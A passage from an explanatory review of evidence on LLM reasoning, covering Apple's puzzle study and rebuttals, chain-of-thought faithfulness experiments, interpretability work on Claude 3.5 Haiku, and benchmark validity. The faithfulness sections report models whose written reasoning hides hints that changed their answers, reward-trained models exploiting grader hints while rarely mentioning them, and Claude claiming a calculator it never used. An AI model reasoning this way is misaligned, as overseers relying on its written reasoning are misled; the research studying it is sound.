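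That may account for some of the shorter outputs, but stopping early doesn't cause illegal moves. In the ten-disk puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still ran into trouble at around eight disks. Two copies that took turns and shared a memory did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making any illegal move. The output limit therefore explains little beyond the failures on the tallest towers.

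Lawsen's objection about River Crossing was much stronger. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple's researchers originally included such cases and marked the models wrong. They limited the revised version to five pairs or fewer, and point out that the models were already failing at three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable cases. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings, but had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

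The version with a four-person boat takes many moves but is easy. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solver has to find that routine only once. With three seats, few sequences work, and a promising start can lead to a dead end. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Lawsen made the same argument about the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule determines each move.

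The last main objection was that the models could solve the puzzle in another form. Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. In only a few trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this in under 5,000 tokens, with what Lawsen calls very high accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals nothing about a model's understanding. They are right that it doesn't show the model could have invented the method. But it does show that the model has the method in a usable form, so its failure when writing out the moves can't come from not knowing what to do.

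### Which findings survive

The models Apple tested did collapse, but a sudden collapse is weak evidence that a model has no general method. By the $p^n$ rule, a solver that knows the method and slips on 1% of moves completes five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and eight disks only 8% of the time. On a tall enough tower, its first mistake comes at around move 100 on average, which is close to what Apple saw with ten disks. With 12 disks, however, Claude sometimes failed before move 50, and a constant error rate doesn't explain why mistakes would come earlier on a taller tower. Shojaee and colleagues also found that R1 still collapsed at eight disks when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, though the model can still make mistakes without random sampling.

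The test with the supplied algorithm is less informative than it looks. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models already knew the plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. If so, supplying it would make no difference. Apple's researchers added Checker Jumping to answer this criticism, because its solution is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for it was to try each legal move and back up after a dead end, which leaves the search to the model. Neither puzzle shows what happens when a model receives an efficient method it didn't already know.

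*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a later experiment partly from Apple, gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asked for one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks. Taking a vote among repeated answers can correct errors like these, which is how Meyerson and colleagues completed a million moves. In Checker Jumping, most moves were easy, but on a few hard ones the models were wrong more than half the time, so voting confirmed the wrong move. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 checkers of each colour, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16.

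Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combined the predictions made from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2's success with 15 checkers rose from 0% to 100%. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so a mixture of models might do even better. These results support a narrower version of Apple's claim. Unlike an ordinary program, the models did not apply an explicit strategy equally well at every move. But the failures were confined to certain moves and a better harness fixed much of the problem, which is evidence against a fundamental barrier.

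Newer models can also solve much longer problems before they collapse. On the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not manage four steps in one turn. R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The task is easier than the Tower of Hanoi, because each step is a lookup and an addition, but it tests the same kind of careful bookkeeping. In Blocks World, the models Apple tested had collapsed by about 30 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since matched the best conventional planning programs on tests that include hundreds of blocks.

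In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine puzzles, each at rising levels of difficulty, and still found collapses with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. The strongest models collapsed at higher levels than the others, but none did best on every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels of a puzzle about satisfying logical conditions, Gemini 3 Pro alone solved the fourth level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, and DeepSeek V3.2 alone solved the sixth level of Rubik's Cube. Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden drop as a sign that models use shortcuts rather than real algorithmic reasoning. But their own formula for compounding errors predicts a sudden drop in the Tower of Hanoi even without shortcuts, since each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The uneven results across puzzles are better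 evidence for their view, because a single general skill at following rules should not produce different winners on different puzzles.

River Crossing is the part of Apple's study that I would expect a skeptic to lean on today, and with some justice.

The puzzle with three pairs takes only eleven moves, too few for small errors to add up, so failures on it suggest that the models have trouble searching for a solution or keeping track of the constraints. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle on the web. Newer models have improved here too. In tests by Utsho and colleagues, most models often collapsed on River Crossing, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were exceptions.

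### A catalogue of failures

By 2026, there were enough studies of this kind to fill a long review. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts them by type of reasoning and type of failure. Some failures are fundamental and affect many tasks, some are specific to one field of application, and some are failures of robustness, where small changes to a problem change the result. The review explicitly leaves open whether language models reason as people do. It aims to bring scattered findings together so that researchers can look for common causes.

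In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a much stronger conclusion. Marcus has criticised deep learning's handling of reasoning since at least 2012. He argues that the review shows major problems everywhere the reviewers looked, even in systems sold as reasoning models, after close to a trillion dollars of spending. He recommends looking for alternatives to language models. He also discloses that Noah Goodman, one of the reviewers, once worked at Marcus's start-up.

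Marcus is right that the failures are numerous and varied. But a review that looks for failures will find them, and it doesn't measure how often current models fail or whether failures from two years ago still occur. The history of the GSM-Symbolic problems and of Blocks World shows how much this matters. The catalogue is good evidence that models don't reason reliably in every domain, but many individual failures have already gone away in newer models, so it is poor evidence that their architecture prevents them from improving.

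### Rules from invented languages

The "stochastic parrot" charge comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Its strong form holds that a language model only reproduces surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, and never forms abstractions. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, by Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, tested this strong form in September 2026 with rules from invented languages. The prompts described each rule in ordinary English and gave no examples of correct output. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so a model that followed common word patterns would tend to get them wrong.

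One group of tasks compared what models wrote when a prompt only mentioned a feature and when it told them to use it. Another told models to be irrelevant, which conflicts with the usual tendency of neighbouring words to be related in meaning. A third asked for translations into an invented language and compared them with an answer key. The researchers collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, Qwen with and without written reasoning, OLMo, and a Llama model that had only been pre-trained. They varied the wording of most prompts so that the results wouldn't depend on a particular phrase.

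For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instruction, and for most rules most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Llama's shifts were in the right direction but weaker. Zimmerman and colleagues wanted to show that a language model can follow an unfamiliar rule from its description alone. One older model is enough to show this, so the argument holds even though none of the models tested was near the frontier in September 2026.

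The result refutes the strong charge but not milder ones. The models often drifted back towards ordinary-sounding text, and moving in the right direction is a much lower standard than getting the answer right. Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim to have shown human-like understanding, or even reasoning. They also apply their argument to benchmarks. Familiar word patterns usually favour the same answer as the meaning of the question, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them produced it. A test with weak construct validity can therefore yield a high score. Their own tasks avoid this problem by making the two favour different answers, but these tasks are far removed from anything people use language models for.

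### What a failed puzzle implies about dangerous tasks

These experiments separate three things that a single score combines. New questions and new numbers test for recall, and the strongest models now pass most such tests. Altered rules and invented languages test whether a model can follow an instruction that goes against its habits, which models can do, though unevenly. Longer puzzles test careful execution, where progress has been fastest and a harness helps most. The results partly confirm the second premise of the argument through general intelligence, that high scores reflect a real ability to reason. The ability is real, but it varies with the form of the problem in ways that nobody can yet predict well.

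A model's failure at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence that it would fail at dangerous tasks. The models Apple tested had no tools, received no feedback on their moves, and failed if they made one mistake. Someone attacking a computer system can let a model write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and one success among many attempts may be enough. Attacks also don't have to be novel, so a model that struggles with unfamiliar rules can still do harm with a familiar method.

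A model's failure on a test is more reassuring when the dangerous task resembles the test in the relevant way. In a long laboratory project, for example, a false assumption may go unnoticed for weeks, and no program will report the error. The agents in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* that carried on with bad data would probably waste much of a malicious user's time on such a project. But the same weakness makes accidents more likely. An agent with access to a company's records can do a great deal of damage by accepting a false premise and completing every remaining step.

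## Studies of the written reasoning and of the model's internals

In experiments that change a problem, researchers infer the model's method from its answers. But a wrong process can produce a right answer. For example, a pupil can copy the answer from a neighbour and then write out a calculation that leads to it. Some researchers therefore examine the process by adding something to the prompt that might influence the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions that influence, or by studying the network's internal activity while it works.

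### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). This pattern pulled later answers towards (A). In other prompts, a supposed expert favoured one option. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that such cues systematically shifted the answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* identifies the models as GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 and illustrates the effect with a quiz on the capital of Australia. A model might choose Sydney because it is option (A), then justify the choice by the city's fame.

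Those models predate reasoning training. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding six kinds of hint to questions from two academic benchmarks. As Young recounts, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's written reasoning acknowledged it in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made a model use such hints more, a form of specification gaming, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes reasoning models that used hints to answer a question while writing that they saw none.

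Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that option. Over about 10,000 such switches, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

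| What the prompt added | Switches where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had supposedly chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

I would not put much weight on the exact acknowledgement rates. Young's figure for R1 is 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the criterion for acknowledgement was broader, or the hosted model had changed. A second method of judging the same 10,000 texts gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. But by either method, every model failed to mention some of the hints that changed its answers.

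*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to examine option C more closely, and the model then chooses C because of the argument it writes for it. The text omits the opinion but gives the actual reason for the answer.

Tests with planted hints also differ from most ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard questions and looked for inconsistencies. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. The rate of unfaithful reasoning was 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with long written reasoning. The same Claude model acknowledged only 25% of the hints that influenced its answers.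 These results are compatible because the 25% covers only cases where a hint had changed the answer, and most ordinary questions contain nothing that would have that effect.

### Two steps inside the network

A model also computes within each pass through its layers, and those steps aren't written out as text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. A model trained on a similar sentence could have memorized the completion and skipped both steps.

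Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. The researchers then traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to make the word Austin a more likely output.

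This diagram described the substitute, so they tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. In the most telling test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the change. The model was using an intermediate result that it never wrote out.

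The diagram also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, a stored link that ran alongside the two-step path. For this prompt, the model both reasoned and recalled the answer.

In the same study, Claude's written reasoning matched its internal computation in one case and departed from it in others. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its features computed the root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation. In a third prompt, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to fit, but changing the suggestion in the square-root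 problem didn't alter the result.

Later work measures such influences more systematically with probes, small classifiers trained to detect one particular fact from a network's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted, before a model had written anything, whether it would use a planted hint. The probes were as accurate as a language model that read the entire written reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues read the internal activity at each written token to find where the text starts to diverge from the computation.

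Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The Dallas case shows that a language model can compute an intermediate step without writing it down, but it is not evidence of how often models do this.

Other tests suggest that the ability is real but unreliable. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had models immediately answer questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Each model's three-step score is close to the square of its two-step score (36% and about 10%), as the rule for compounding errors predicts if each additional link succeeds equally often.

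Models may answer questions about familiar facts using memorised shortcuts, so *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) tested an even simpler question on newly trained models with up to 8 billion weights. The prompt gave the birth years of three people. For three others, it said only which of the first three was born in the same year, and it asked for the birth year of one of these others. No model reliably beat guessing. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) says the mechanism behind such unwritten steps is still not well understood.

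### Models that have seen only arithmetic

Researchers can rarely be sure what a commercial model was trained on. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch only on synthetic word problems. Each problem states in random order how some quantities depend on others. For example, it might give the number of classrooms in each school and bags in each classroom, add irrelevant facts, and ask how many bags a school has. The arithmetic wraps round after 22, which keeps the sums easy. The harder set allows at least 90 trillion solution patterns, far too many for a model with about 100 million weights to memorise, and no pattern in the test appeared in training.

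The models solved 99% of problems of the lengths they had trained on and most problems longer than any in training, though accuracy fell to about 80% on the hardest. Their solutions almost never included an unnecessary calculation, which suggested that they had identified the relevant quantities in advance. In support of this, a probe applied before the model wrote the first step predicted which quantities the solution would need, with 99.8% accuracy on 15-step problems and 94.7% on 23-step ones.

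A probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it, so this evidence is weaker than the switch from Austin to Sacramento. The models' mistakes provide some evidence that the network does use it. When a solution included an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually classified that quantity as necessary before the model began writing. In those cases, the error was already present in the network's activity and didn't come from an unlucky choice of words.

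In September 2026, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues revisited this set-up in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used a program to check every written step against the problem. They also trained some models on solutions swapped in from other problems, some on solutions whose opening sentences were scrambled, and some on answers alone.

| Written steps in training | Correct at 15 steps | Correct at 20 steps | Correct at 23 steps |
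|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Taken from other problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

None of these models was trained on problems longer than 15 steps, and always answering zero would score about 15%. On long problems, valid steps therefore helped greatly, while steps from unrelated problems did not help. The scrambled solutions show that text can be useful without being a valid derivation, although nearly four-fifths of their tokens were unchanged.

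Even the model trained only on valid solutions sometimes reached correct answers through invalid reasoning. The share of its correct answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% at 15 steps to 31.6% at 23 steps. More than half of the invalid solutions at 23 steps looked fine on their own, and the program found the mistake only by comparing them with the problem. Some were near misses, in which a step used the wrong quantity but that quantity happened to have the right value. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from such small models to the leading ones, but the trend is a reason to test whether the leading models' written reasoning is also less dependable on unfamiliar problems.

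They also dispute the evidence for planning. Every training solution was as short as possible, and every training question asked about the final quantity in the chain. A model that always calculated towards the end would therefore seem to be choosing only the necessary steps. When they changed only the quantity asked about in a harder kind of problem, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%, and nearly all the extra steps led towards the old endpoint. This is good evidence of a habit learned from the training data. But about 90% of the correct solutions still contained no unnecessary steps, so the model wasn't always calculating to the end.

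### The dispute over what the text means

John Pavlus asked researchers on both sides how to interpret findings like these for his July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that reasoning models do get more answers right, but that their written reasoning isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside them, and much of it can be removed without harming the result.

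The last point rests partly on *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which measured how much each written step affected a model's answers to mathematics questions. Quanta reports that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect. According to the paper, its method is approximate and may not capture every causal route. Some of the steps with minimal effect may still be useful as checks, since a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged.

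Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who worked on the retest of Ye's models, compares the written text to mumbling that jogs the memory. He thinks the words make the model more likely to retrieve something resembling a solution from its training, and that their meaning is largely incidental. He stresses that this is a working hypothesis. Quanta supports it with a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would, and points to its solution in May 2026 of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI's published account of that model's reasoning is a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model, so it can't show how closely the original text matched the computation.

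The mumbling account fits the results with dots well, but it has trouble explaining the long problems in the experiment by Kambhampati's own group, where irrelevant steps didn't help. One explanation from transformer theory is that blank tokens can't carry intermediate results. A thought experiment from Bar-Ilan University, which TecnoAndroid describes, seems to me a better analogy. Someone solving a problem at a blackboard loses their memory every ten seconds and can leave one word on the board each time. The words have to help with the next attempt, so they can't be arbitrary on a long problem, but they don't preserve the thinking that produced them.

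Neither side's view settles how capable a model is. Mitchell points out that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, works through statistical associations that nobody fully understands and writes no reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku does take a real intermediate step to get from Dallas to Austin, but that is little evidence of whether it could carry out a dangerous project. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, whatever process found it. The process matters more when nobody can check the result, which is why Mitchell wants right answers for the right reasons. For instance, a doctor who relies on a model's diagnosis may have only its written reasoning to judge by, and that text may leave out what decided the answer.

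## Benchmark scores and what they measure

Most claims about a model's abilities rest on how many answers it gets right, regardless of how it produced them. A benchmark score measures performance on one set of questions, and it is evidence of reasoning only if success on those questions predicts success on a much larger class of problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they can't observe directly, such as personality.

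Construct validity depends partly on how well a test covers its domain. The AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a test made only of such problems wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers. A test can also leave out whole kinds of reasoning. For example, one that only asks for the next number in a sequence covers neither deduction nor planning.

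A valid test should also agree with related measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and MATH scores should correlate more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with scores on a geography quiz. If they don't, the scores might reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks rather than mathematical reasoning.

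The third part is predicting performance on other tasks. Suppose a firm chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its high reasoning score. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the firm would first need evidence that models with higher scores are better at filling in tax forms.

### What it means to measure reasoning

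Freiesleben compares three philosophical accounts of validity. On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the ability exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Tests of language models can rarely meet this standard. Researchers who made Claude answer Sacramento instead of Austin found a cause of one answer, but nobody has found a mechanism for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to stop talking about models' abilities until someone finds one.

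In the inferential account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, researchers judge whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. This judgment involves no claim about what exists inside the model. Freiesleben objects that the account does little to help researchers work out what reasoning is, currently the most disputed question.

Freiesleben prefers the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They held that a concept such as reasoning gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relationships with other abilities and with observable tasks. One established theory of human abilities links reasoning to working memory, and other research suggests that reasoning is largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. A benchmark designer would first write down such a network, then build a test for each task in it, combine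 the tests into a reasoning score, and check whether the scores of many models show the expected relationships. If models had excellent reasoning but poor working memory, as some studies suggest, either the tests or the network would have to change. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

The weak point in Freiesleben's account is the choice of network, which starts from the human theory so that "reasoning" keeps the meaning people expect. Kearns rejects this approach because people and language models are different systems, and cites a study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark results into the human categories and couldn't get an acceptable fit. The inferential account is also more useful for judging risk than Freiesleben allows, because it focuses on whether a score justifies expecting the model to succeed at a particular harmful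 project. Correlations between tests aren't enough to establish that without evidence about the project itself.

### Whether reasoning stands apart from other abilities

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with each other, although tests of the same ability would be expected to agree more closely.

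The researchers also predicted whether a model would answer a given question correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one ability score per model with predictions based on a separate score for each benchmark. They measured the predictions' accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With one reasoning benchmark and one knowledge benchmark, separate scores improved accuracy by 0.011, less than the 0.016 improvement for two reasoning benchmarks. These tests therefore give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as different abilities.

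Tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tended to rank models alike when they used another language model as the marker, even if they were meant to measure different things. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, followed scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer John, but so may a model that reasons badly. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model has only become better at reasoning.

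The tests may fail to isolate reasoning, or models that are better at one thing may be better at most things. Desai and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't control for such a general ability. A general ability would support the argument that relies on general intelligence, but a more ordinary explanation is that larger models do better on nearly every test.

Kearns tried to separate size from ability, using 4,395 models with downloadable weights and 19 tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. One of the tasks is to keep track of shuffled objects, much like the five-cup problem. The usual statistical method assumes that a few hidden abilities explain all the scores:

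$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of a model's scores, $f$ is the list of its hidden abilities, $L$ gives the weight of each ability in each task, and $e$ is error. With this method, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that the factor mostly reflected a model's size, meaning the number of weights it has, and so built a version in which size influences the abilities and the abilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve. Two large factors then replaced the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A third, which explained 14%, resembled a smaller factor that the usual method had already found. It appeared mainly in the largest models and mattered most for tasks that require keeping track of several steps.

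Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size, but the results don't support this well. A version of the method with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave nearly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably broke up the dominant factor. The new method predicted scores on withheld tasks with a lower average error than its main rival (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from one task. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.64 before Kearns removed the estimated effect of size and 0.48 afterwards, so models may well share some general ability beyond what size explains. The data cover only multiple-choice questions and models submitted before March 2025, so they can't show how far this applies to the leading reasoning models.

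### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers address validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the 445.

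| Practice | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of abilities whose meaning experts dispute. At least 27% of the benchmarks took some questions from whatever data was easy to get, which makes poor coverage more likely.

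These figures depend a good deal on judgement. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and everything since 2024. But the low use of statistics takes little interpretation to identify, and it weakens many published rankings.

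Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as a worked example. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics. The score is weaker evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic. Many disputes about benchmarks arise because someone uses a test that is sound for a modest claim to support a larger one.

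### Contamination and faulty questions

Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, because benchmark questions spread across the web and developers train models on text from the web. Besides exact copies of the questions, a model may have seen paraphrases, worked solutions to similar questions, or discussions of the benchmark. Even without such exposure, developers can overfit to a test if they keep choosing the training methods that raise its score.

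No method detects every form of contamination. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), researchers can search the training data, check whether the model predicts the test's wording suspiciously well, or compare scores on the test with scores on similar new questions. Outsiders usually can't search the training data of commercial models, and checks on wording work poorly for paraphrases. Comparing scores avoids both problems, but the new questions must be as difficult as the originals. Between GSM8K and the newly written GSM1k, the drop in scores varied by model and was larger for some versions of Phi and Mistral. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of contamination for each model and test.

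Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer in the key, or no single right answer. In 2022, Edwin Chen of the data company Surge AI reported that 30% of the labels in a Google dataset of emotions were wrong. If 5% of the keys in a multiple-choice reasoning test are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and one that scores 98% has probably learned some of the errors. Faulty questions can also make a model seem to reason badly, as when Apple's researchers marked models wrong on River Crossing puzzles that had no solution.

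### Saturation and missing error bars

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly, near the highest level anyone has reached, that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 benchmarks. They took the gap between the best model's score $s_1$ and the fifth-best model's score $s_5$, divided it by the expected error $SE$ in that gap, and converted the result into an index:

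$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the error. Ulurmak and Kurban report that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks written by experts were less saturated.

The count depends heavily on how one estimates the error. Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 94% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. By their method, the test counts as 100 questions and the index is about 0.74, which they class as high. With the full 10,000 questions, the index is practically zero. When they switched to the full number, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, though the order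 from most to least saturated changed little. The "nearly half" figure is therefore much less secure than the ranking.

Saturation can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. But a saturated test is less useful for forecasting, because it can't show whether the next model is slightly better or far better.

Scores on small tests vary a lot by chance. A model that gets 80% on 30 independent questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so a five-point lead over another model means very little by itself. The wording of the prompt adds more uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which small format changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points. Newer models may be steadier, but you can't tell from a single score on a single prompt.

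### Scoring rules that create jumps

In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which they called "emergent". On one arithmetic task, small models failed almost completely, and accuracy began to climb only beyond a certain amount of training. If dangerous abilities arrive in this way, tests on today's models give little warning of them.

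Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the scorer accepts only an exact match, and errors on different tokens are independent. If a better model raises the accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from

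$$0.80^{10} \approx 0.11 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

When the average number of correct tokens in a ten-token answer rises from 8 to 9.5, the rate of exact matches rises from 11% to 60%. This follows from the $p^n$ rule, with tokens in place of steps. Steady improvement in correct tokens therefore looks like a sudden leap on a graph of exact matches. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on addition problems, the sudden gains became gradual.

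Later work found jumps that this account doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and measured the probability they gave to the right answer, which can rise smoothly. That probability still began to rise only after the models' general error at predicting text had fallen below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add, varying the random starting point, and the results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure.

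Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, considers four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula Schaeffer and colleagues used wouldn't class this as emergence, although the last step looks like a jump. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think Schaeffer and colleagues' work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The scoring rule explains some sudden abilities, probably many, but not all.

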